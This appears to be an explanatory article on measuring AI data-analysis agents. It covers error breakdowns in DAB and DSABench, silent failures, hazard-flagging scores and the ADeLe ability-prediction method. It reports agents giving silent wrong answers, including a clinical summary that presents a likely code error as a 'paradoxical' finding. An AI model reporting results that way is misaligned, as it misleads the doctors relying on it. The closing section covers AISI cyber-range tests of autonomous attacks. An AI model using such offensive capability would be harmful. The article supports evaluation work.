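The artificial mess in DAB is more regular than the mess in real data. In the first version, 47 of the 54 queries require extracting values from text, but a fixed rule works on every row for 31 of them, such as looking for the number before the word "stars". The other 16 require judgement about individual rows, such as deciding what a news article is about.

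#### Fifty attempts at each query

Each of five models attempted every query 50 times. The main score, pass@1, is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds. The researchers also report pass@50, the share of queries that the model solved at least once in 50 attempts. A query that a model solves in 5 of its 50 attempts counts as 10% in pass@1 and 100% in pass@50. Both scores weight the 12 datasets equally.

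Gemini 3 Pro did best, with a pass@1 of 38% and a pass@50 of 69%. GPT-5 mini followed with a pass@1 of 30%, ahead of the larger GPT-5.2 with 25%.

The two scores together help with diagnosis. If a model solves a query in some attempts, it probably has the necessary abilities but doesn't use them reliably. If it fails 50 times in a row, the problem is more likely to be systematic. No model solved any of the three patent queries, whose dates appear in varied wordings such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019". Every agent tried to extract these dates with fixed text patterns, and none switched to another method. Still, pass@50 can overstate what a model can do, because one of 50 answers to a question like "Which decade?" may be right by luck.

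A later version of DAB has 104 queries, and its best pass@1 is 57%. This score isn't directly comparable with the earlier 38%, because the new version added 50 queries from five more datasets and allowed only five attempts at each query. A fairer sign of progress is the score of Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 44% on the original 54 queries in the same basic agent.

All these scores may be too high. The marking program checks only whether the response contains the right answer and ignores anything else the agent listed. For example, an agent asked to name the English-language novels with a perfect rating would pass if it named every novel with a perfect rating, whatever the language. The error analysis excludes such runs, so mistakes that make a list too long are probably more common than it suggests.

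#### A publication year from an ISBN

In one query, the agent had to find the decade of publication with the highest average rating, counting only decades with at least ten rated books. The right answer is the 2020s. The publication dates were now in prose, so the agent had to extract each year from the "details" column.

In one failed run, the agent searched that column for any four-digit number starting with 19 or 20 and, if it found several, kept the smallest. One book came out in 2004, but its details included an ISBN, the number that identifies an edition, which contained the digits 1932, so the rule assigned the book to the 1930s. The code ran without errors, and the agent went on to compare decades using wrong years.

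Ma and colleagues classify this as a faulty implementation, meaning that the agent had the right plan and data but carried out the plan incorrectly. In the scheme above, it would be a failed extraction. Comparing 20 of the extracted years with the sentences they came from would probably have exposed the error. Newer models seem to avoid this error, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved all three book queries in each of its five attempts.

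#### What the error analysis found

Three of the researchers developed the categories by reading 30 failed runs, all from the book dataset. GPT-5 then sorted 1,147 wrong answers from all the datasets, normally choosing the one category that best explained each failure.

| Cause of the wrong answer | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty implementation | 45% | 57% |
| Wrong plan | 40% | 31% |
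| Wrong data | 15% | 11% |

In both versions, planning and implementation errors together account for at least 85% of wrong answers. The split between the two is less certain, because the later version reports kappa values of only 0.42 to 0.46 for the judging. There is also no error type for misread units or categories, so those mistakes had to be counted under another type.

The percentages leave out runs that ended without an answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended 63% of its runs that way, mostly just after the harness had shortened a long result and saved the rest to a file. The model could have opened the file but stopped instead.

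The agents had few opportunities to pick the wrong source, which explains the low figure for wrong data more simply than skill at choosing data does. The prompt listed the databases for each query, usually just two, and described their tables and columns. It also included hints, such as that the "details" column might hold necessary information about a book.

Hasura's comparison of PromptQL with the basic agent suggests that finding the right data matters more in DAB than the error analysis implies. Before answering questions, PromptQL examines the databases and prepares notes on what the columns contain and how the tables relate. With Claude Opus 4.6 in both agents, PromptQL scored 51% and the basic agent 44%. PromptQL's largest gains, of 20 to 40 points, were on four datasets where, according to Ma and colleagues, the main difficulty is finding the relevant tables and columns. But it did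 worse than the basic agent on three other datasets, including one where it scored zero and the basic agent scored 40%. Hasura was testing its own product, which also uses different prompts from the basic agent, so the notes may not explain the gains.

### When choosing and interpreting data is harder

*DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, October 2026) makes the choice of data much harder. It gives agents a catalogue of 11 to 166 databases and a request that usually requires several of them. For example, an agent may have to find the title of the newest film in one database and then look up the song with the same title in another. In 105 of the 815 tasks, the request is ambiguous, and the right databases depend on what the user meant.

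An agent has to choose exactly the right databases, recognise how the queries depend on one another, and get a correct result from each query. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result for choosing databases, at 60.6%. When agents also had to describe the structure correctly, the best result fell to 34.7%, achieved by Claude Opus 5. In a separate experiment where agents could ask one clarifying question, the best score for the whole workflow was 17.0%.

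The researchers also followed the same tasks through all three stages, without clarifying questions. These are the results for Claude Opus 5. The half points come from the ambiguous tasks, where each of two interpretations counts for half.

| Stage | Tasks still right | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 815 | – |
| Exactly the right databases | 482.5 | 332.5 |
| Right structure | 282 | 200.5 |
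| Every query correct | 94 | 188 |

More tasks failed at choosing the databases than at any other stage, 41% of the total. But the last stage, the queries, had the highest failure rate, with two-thirds of the 282 tasks that reached it failing there. Which stage ranks as the biggest problem therefore depends on whether a tester counts failed tasks or compares failure rates.

Some of these losses don't reflect poor ability. The structure score requires a correct label for the type of task, so an agent can lose points even if its queries would have worked. Luo and colleagues also warn that some requests leave out conditions that are in the answer key, which would make correct queries look wrong.

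In the ambiguous tasks, agents made many wrong choices because they didn't ask which reading was intended. An agent that commits to one of the two readings can be right for at most one of them, so its score for choosing databases can't exceed 50%. Agents scored 18–20% without asking questions and 58–61% when they could ask one question and get an answer. The coding scheme would count a run that fails this way as "wrong dataset", but a better search tool wouldn't have fixed it.

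#### Finding a value in a tool's output

A system can have the right source and still take the wrong value from it. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about data returned by online services for hotels, car hire, shopping and financial filings. The data was in JSON, a format for nested, labelled values, and the models either answered directly or wrote code to find the answer.

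The researchers then added a schema, a description of the data's structure that lists the fields and their types. This raised accuracy for all 15 models when they wrote code, but for only 7 when they answered directly. A schema contains less information than a feature description, because it may not show how a value is written or what it means. In one case, the schema listed the price as text but didn't show that every price began with "USD", which the code had to handle. Including the full data in the prompt as well gave the best results.

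Kate and colleagues also classified 50 failures by hand. Some answers had the right field from the wrong record, such as the floor area of a different type of hotel room. Others confused fields with similar names, such as "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy". The rest were mostly formatting mistakes and code that crashed. Code from the two strongest models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, almost never crashed, so when they gave wrong answers through code, it was usually because the code ran but did the wrong thing.

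For some of the models, the researchers also cut the data down to the parts that the answer required, which is a form of oracle input. Accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model, which suggests that locating the right value was a large part of the difficulty. But the cut also made the data 12 times shorter, and the same study found that models do worse on longer data. All the models are now at least a year old.

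#### A clinical analysis with one dataset

Interpretation can also go wrong when there are no options to choose between. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), 2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a dataset on patients treated for an eye disease and compared its work with a published analysis of the same data. In nine of the 27 runs, the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine, it wrote and carried out its own analysis plan, and in the last nine it followed a plan the researchers supplied.

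When the agent wrote its own plan, seven of the nine runs analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. The code excluded cases exactly on a boundary, which the published analysis included. Five of the nine runs also reported the effect of initial eyesight per letter on an eye chart instead of per five letters, the usual unit. The reported ratio of 1.075 is correct per letter and equals about 1.44 per five letters, but a doctor who assumed the usual unit would think the effect was far smaller than it is.

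The supplied plan fixed the boundary in seven of the eight runs that finished. But the agent often included the number of injections in the statistical model, even though the plan contained an instruction to leave it out and the reason for doing so. Four of the eight runs produced ratios of 1.22 to 1.26, compared with 1.43 in the published analysis.

Good plans did not always lead to good code. The agent's two best plans led to the worst results. One correctly treated eyesight as a continuous measure, but the code divided it into categories and crashed. The other excluded the number of injections, but the code included it. The least detailed plan led to the most accurate selection of patients. Nine plans are too few to establish a general pattern, but they are a good reason to check the code itself.

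### Why the ranking of causes differs

Much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from differences in what they give the agent. Selection errors are rare in DAB because it supplies the relevant databases with descriptions and hints, and common in DSABench because it supplies a large catalogue. But a large folder doesn't always make selection the main problem. In KramaBench, supplying the right files raised the best systems' scores only slightly.

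How the error categories are defined also matters. In the clinical study, the code dropped 184 eyes because of a wrong boundary. Under DAB's categories, this would be a faulty implementation, since the agent used the right table. Yan and colleagues, who found that a wrong scope or selection of data was the most common silent error, would probably count it as a selection error. The ISBN failure could be an extraction error or a coding error. Before comparing rankings from two studies, a tester should therefore reclassify a sample of runs from one study using the other's categories.

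The rule for attributing a failure to a step also affects the result. DSABench stops at the first failed stage, which favours early causes. A task that fails at selection never counts as a query failure, even if the queries would have failed too. DAB's judge picks the category that best explains the wrong answer, so it can choose a later mistake over an earlier one.

Finally, the mix of causes changes as models improve. Once a model rarely writes code that crashes, a larger share of its remaining errors will come from misunderstanding the data or the question, even if it makes no more of those errors than before. A cause's share of failures can even rise while the cause becomes less frequent. Suppose a system fails 40 of 100 tasks, 10 of them because of misread units, and a new version fails 16 tasks, 8 of them because of misread units. The share due to units has doubled from 25% to 50%,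 although the number has fallen from 10 to 8. A tester should therefore report both the number of failures from each cause and its share of the total.

### Counting silent failures

Most wrong answers in these studies came without a crash. In DAB, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini almost never crashed or gave up, but they succeeded only 25% and 30% of the time, so they gave a wrong answer in roughly seven attempts out of ten. Some of those answers may have included a warning, so the rate of silent failures could be lower. Silent failures were also the majority in the runs that Yan and colleagues examined.

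Repeating a run doesn't always reveal the problem. In the clinical study, all six runs in two of the agent's three modes arrived at the same wrong number of eyes.

The written summaries were not a reliable safeguard either. Wu and colleagues rated 8 of the 17 as fully satisfactory, and 2 contained errors that could mislead a doctor. In one of these, the agent wrote that patients with better initial eyesight "paradoxically" kept good eyesight for a shorter time. It described the result as odd but presented it as a finding instead of a possible mistake in its code.

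#### Scoring whether a system flags its doubts

To score warnings, the tester has to decide in advance which doubts a careful analyst would mention for each task, and then mark the result and the warning separately.

| Answer to the energy request | Accompanying note | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| West, up 13.3% | "West's 2025 figure is a monthly bill from the report, multiplied by 12" | Right, with a useful note |
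| West, up 13.3% | None | Right, but harder to check |
| East, up 10% | "West appears to fall by 91%, so the unit may be wrong" | Wrong, but flagged |
| East, up 10% | "The data may contain errors" | Silent failure |

The general warning in the last row doesn't count, because it would fit any dataset and gives the analyst nothing to check. The tester should also record the number of unwarranted warnings. A system that attaches ten warnings to every answer will mention most real problems, but people will soon stop reading the warnings.

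Chen and Arifuzzaman used separate marks of this kind in DiscRun-Bench, which has 33 versions of ten data-preparation tasks. Each task contains known hazards, such as missing sources or inconsistent units. A program compares the prepared data with the correct values and separately searches the agent's written answer for words that refer to each hazard. An agent passes only if its data is correct and its answer mentions the hazards required for that version. The prompt names a hazard in some versions but not in others, which helps distinguish failing to notice a problem from failing to handle it.

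Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 74% of the hazards on average. When the researchers added a planning stage before the work and a checking stage after it, without telling the model which hazards to expect, the average rose to 90%. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 85% without these stages. On versions that didn't name a hazard, Haiku's average rose from 57% to 74%. The model could evidently notice many hazards it had not mentioned before. Planning seems to have helped much more than checking, since retries after a failed check accounted for only about 6% of the improvement in overall scores.

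How often the models missed a hazard depended heavily on its type. Without the extra stages, Haiku missed only 1 of 19 problems with unit conversion, and Sonnet missed none. But when the data's documentation described a different format from the one in the files, Haiku missed the mismatch all 18 times and Sonnet missed it 18 times out of 19. An average rate of flagged doubts would hide this difference, so a tester should report the rate for each type of hazard.

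These rates count only the hazards that an agent mentioned, so unwarranted warnings wouldn't lower them. The keyword search may also credit an agent for using the right word without understanding the problem. To check for both, a tester can read a sample of the warnings and judge whether an analyst who acted on them would have found the mistake.

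## Predicting combined performance from separate scores

Testing combinations of steps and reading failed runs takes a lot of work, and testers have to repeat much of it for every new kind of task. The strongest case for measuring abilities separately is that the scores might predict a system's success on new tasks, so testers would need compound tests less often. They would measure each system's abilities once, rate what a new task requires, and compare the two. If they expected a system to fail, the comparison would also show which ability falls short.

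The most developed method of this kind is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduced it.

### How ADeLe works

ADeLe has 18 scales for rating what a task demands. Eleven are for general abilities, such as logical reasoning or identifying relevant information, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the task is and its volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to complete it. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with a written description of every level. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people can manage each level as the one below it.

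GPT-4o reads each test question alongside these descriptions and rates it on every scale. The energy request might get a 3 for identifying relevant information, because the folder holds tempting wrong files, but a 0 for spatial reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions this way, from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers also rated samples by hand, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs.

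The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models and drew up an ability profile for each. To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, they grouped the questions by how much of it each one requires and left out any that require more of anything else. A model's ability is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3.

Unlike an average score, this figure doesn't depend on how many hard questions a test contains. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. If the test repeated its hardest questions 500 times, that average would fall below 40%, but Llama's ability would still be 4.3.

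A tester can directly compare a system's ability profile with a task's demands. In an example from the paper, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the task requires 4. For better forecasts, the researchers recommend training a predictor for each model. It learns from the demand levels of each question, a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, and whether the model answered correctly. The predictor is a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no checks, such as whether the demand for logic is above 3 and, if so, whether the volume is above 2.

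### How well it predicts

Zhou and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well the predictor separates the questions a model solves from those it fails. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Using a model's average accuracy as the forecast also gives 0.5, because every question gets the same forecast.

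| Basis of the forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, as averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The scores are averages over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones. On new questions from familiar tasks, the fine-tuned language model predicted success as well as the predictor based on demand levels, but training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 4 seconds on a laptop chip for the other. The predictor based on demand levels did better on unfamiliar material. Its forecasts were also closer to the actual success rates. On new benchmarks, they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

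Moving to new benchmarks worsened the forecasts most for models that reason before they answer. GPT-4o's AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, while o1's fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Since the leading models now reason too, o1's results probably better indicate how the method would do today. The researchers expect a more varied set of questions to improve the forecasts.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the method, reports a prediction accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is for familiar tasks and isn't the percentage of forecasts that were correct. A forecast that o1 would solve every question would be right 84% of the time, even though it wouldn't distinguish the questions o1 solves from the ones it fails.

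### Why good forecasts don't rule out interaction

ADeLe's forecasts are better than the alternatives, but they don't show that separate tests can replace compound ones, because few of ADeLe's questions test one ability alone. The predictor learns from a model's results on earlier questions that combine demands, then predicts its results on new ones. The ability scores also come from questions that can demand other abilities up to the same level. If two abilities interfere with each other, both scores already reflect some of the lost performance.

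Separate scores are also harder to find than benchmark names suggest. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are supposed to measure with the abilities their questions require. Nine benchmarks scored 0% for validity, and the best scored 40%.

A random forest can also learn interactions from data. Suppose a model solves 90% of the questions that need either a lot of searching or a lot of calculation, but only 30% of those that need both. With enough examples, the trees will separate out the questions that need both and forecast a score of about 30% for them. The forecast is accurate even though the two abilities interact strongly.

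To find out whether two abilities combine independently, a tester would have to exclude every question that needs both from the training data, then compare the model's results on those questions with the results expected if the abilities did not interact. Zhou and colleagues instead excluded whole tasks and benchmarks. That is a good test of forecasting, but a new benchmark can consist largely of combinations of abilities that were already in the training data.

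Good average results can also hide failures on rare combinations. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions require an unusual combination of two abilities, and the predictor gives the model a 90% chance of solving each one, but the model solves only 20% of them. If all the other forecasts are right, the average error is only 0.7 percentage points, which is smaller than ADeLe's average error of about 1 point on familiar tasks. A user who mostly needs that combination would see the system fail on four out of five such questions.

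ADeLe does allow for small errors that compound, because ten easy additions get a higher rating than one on its volume scale. However, the researchers acknowledge that few of their tasks involve acting step by step, as an agent does. Demands are also harder to rate when the difficulty is in the files. Nobody could tell from the analyst's one-sentence request that the unit of the cost column is stated near the end of the description file.

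### One, two or three underlying abilities

A profile of 18 abilities is most useful if models differ from each other in many ways. Researchers have tried to count those ways with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that would explain why models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Studies have found one, two or three of these underlying abilities.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three capabilities: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which is the ability to predict text. The three were not independent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews this work and reports a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning across the 29 models. Comprehension also rose strongly with model size.

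Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a general ability factor that accounts for 65.6% of the variation in scores. That factor alone fitted the data poorly, so they added a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing. According to the ADeLe Team, the research organisation Epoch AI later found two factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explains 75% of the variation.

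The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variation in scores, but up to three are larger than random data would produce. The researchers used three to predict scores, although two, or more than three, sometimes worked better.

The ADeLe Team gives two further reasons for the disagreement. Factor analysis can't detect an ability that nearly all the models have or nearly all lack, so its results change as new models replace old ones. The benchmarks also cover too narrow a range; Epoch AI's, for example, were mostly about reasoning and mathematics. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* likewise treats its single factor as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

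If one general ability explained nearly all the differences between models' scores, a single overall score would predict success on new tasks about as well as a profile of separate scores. But a model's abilities might still work poorly together. Suppose every model loses 20 points whenever it has to extract a value and write code in the same task. Because the loss is the same for every model, it doesn't change the differences between them, and factor analysis would miss it.

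For the same reason, so few factors can be consistent with the "jaggedness" of language models, which can solve hard problems and fail easy ones. Models could all be weak in the same places and still differ mainly in one general ability, so the ADeLe Team goes too far in calling the two inconsistent. ADeLe's results don't settle the number of factors either, since the predictor did about as well with six of its dimensions as with all 19. Six may be enough to predict performance, but a developer may need the others to understand why a system fails.

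### Safety assessments

In a safety assessment, testers try to find out whether a system could do serious harm, and separate scores can mislead them in either direction. If the scores overstate what the system can do, a developer may restrict a useful product for no good reason, or a company may trust the system with work it can't finish. If they understate what its abilities achieve together, a developer may release a dangerous system.

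The success rate a system needs also depends on who uses it. A company that relies on a system to protect its network needs it to work almost every time, while an attacker can try again after a failure. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. ADeLe's ability scores mark the difficulty level at which a system succeeds 50% of the time, so a tester can't use them directly as a cutoff for either use.

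The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models' hacking abilities both separately and together. In its single-skill challenges, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that such challenges are too simple and unrealistic to evaluate advanced systems. The institute therefore also built cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack from beginning to end.

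The two kinds of test gave very different results in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. On a 32-step cyber range, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, it finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

The lower score on the range doesn't show that the skills interfere with each other. If four of the 32 steps were as hard as an expert-level challenge and the model never failed the others, it would succeed 28% of the time, assuming independent errors. If all 32 were that hard, it would succeed about once in 24,000 attempts. A tester who assumed the latter would have greatly underestimated the model. A useful forecast requires knowing how hard each step is and how often the model can recover from a mistake.

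Single-skill tests also stop being informative once models pass nearly all of them. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview had solved the six longest single-skill tasks every time, and that GPT-5.5 had come close. On the 32-step range, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 3. Ten attempts each are too few to establish that one model is better, but the single-skill scores could hardly have revealed a difference. The test conditions also differed. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on the ranges but only 2.5 million on the single-skill tasks, and it says the lower limit understates what the models can do.

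The newest figures are from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 1 December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results don't reflect what the public versions will do.

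AISI's chief executive had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer, so even specialists who had tested models' hacking skills since 2023 misjudged what the new models could do with those skills. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before, so a list of abilities based on earlier runs could easily have left that out.

Ability profiles can still be useful in safety work. In *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post, a co-author of the ADeLe paper argues that the method could make AI models safer, but warns readers of a likely bias. The most promising use is probably deciding which long exercises to run first. A dangerous task should be near the top of the list if its demands are close to the system's profile. A profile well below the demands is only limited reassurance, because a person or another program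 may supply the missing ability.

### When a profile is enough

A tester can rely on a profile if the system has often handled the same combination of abilities, past forecasts for such tasks were accurate, and a mistake would be easy to fix. If any condition isn't met, the tester should run a compound test.

| Planned use of the system | Decision |
|---|---|
| The usual energy request with next year's files, for an analyst who checks the result | The profile is enough |
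| The first request that needs a figure from a prose report | Compound test, because the combination is new |
| A familiar request of a kind the system has failed more often than forecast | Compound test, because past forecasts were poor |
| A familiar request whose answer sets household subsidies automatically | Compound test, because the stakes are high |

To decide whether a combination is new, the tester can count the earlier tasks that made similar demands on the same abilities together. Tasks that used each ability alone don't qualify, however many there were. If the model or harness changes, old combinations count as new again, at least until the tester has repeated a sample of them.

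To judge past forecasts, the tester needs a record of each prediction and its outcome. Suppose the forecast was 76%. If the system solves 72 of the next 100 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 62% to 80%, which includes the forecast, so the result gives no reason to distrust the profile. If it solves 55, the range is 45% to 65%, which is below the forecast, and the tester should stop relying on the profile for tasks of that kind. The tester should keep separate records for rare combinations because an overall record would hide their results.

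When the stakes are high, a tester needs more than a few successful runs. After 20 successes in a row, a failure rate of up to 14% is still plausible. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent runs without a failure. If the test is for a dangerous ability, a single success proves that the system has it, but 20 failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of up to 14%, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.
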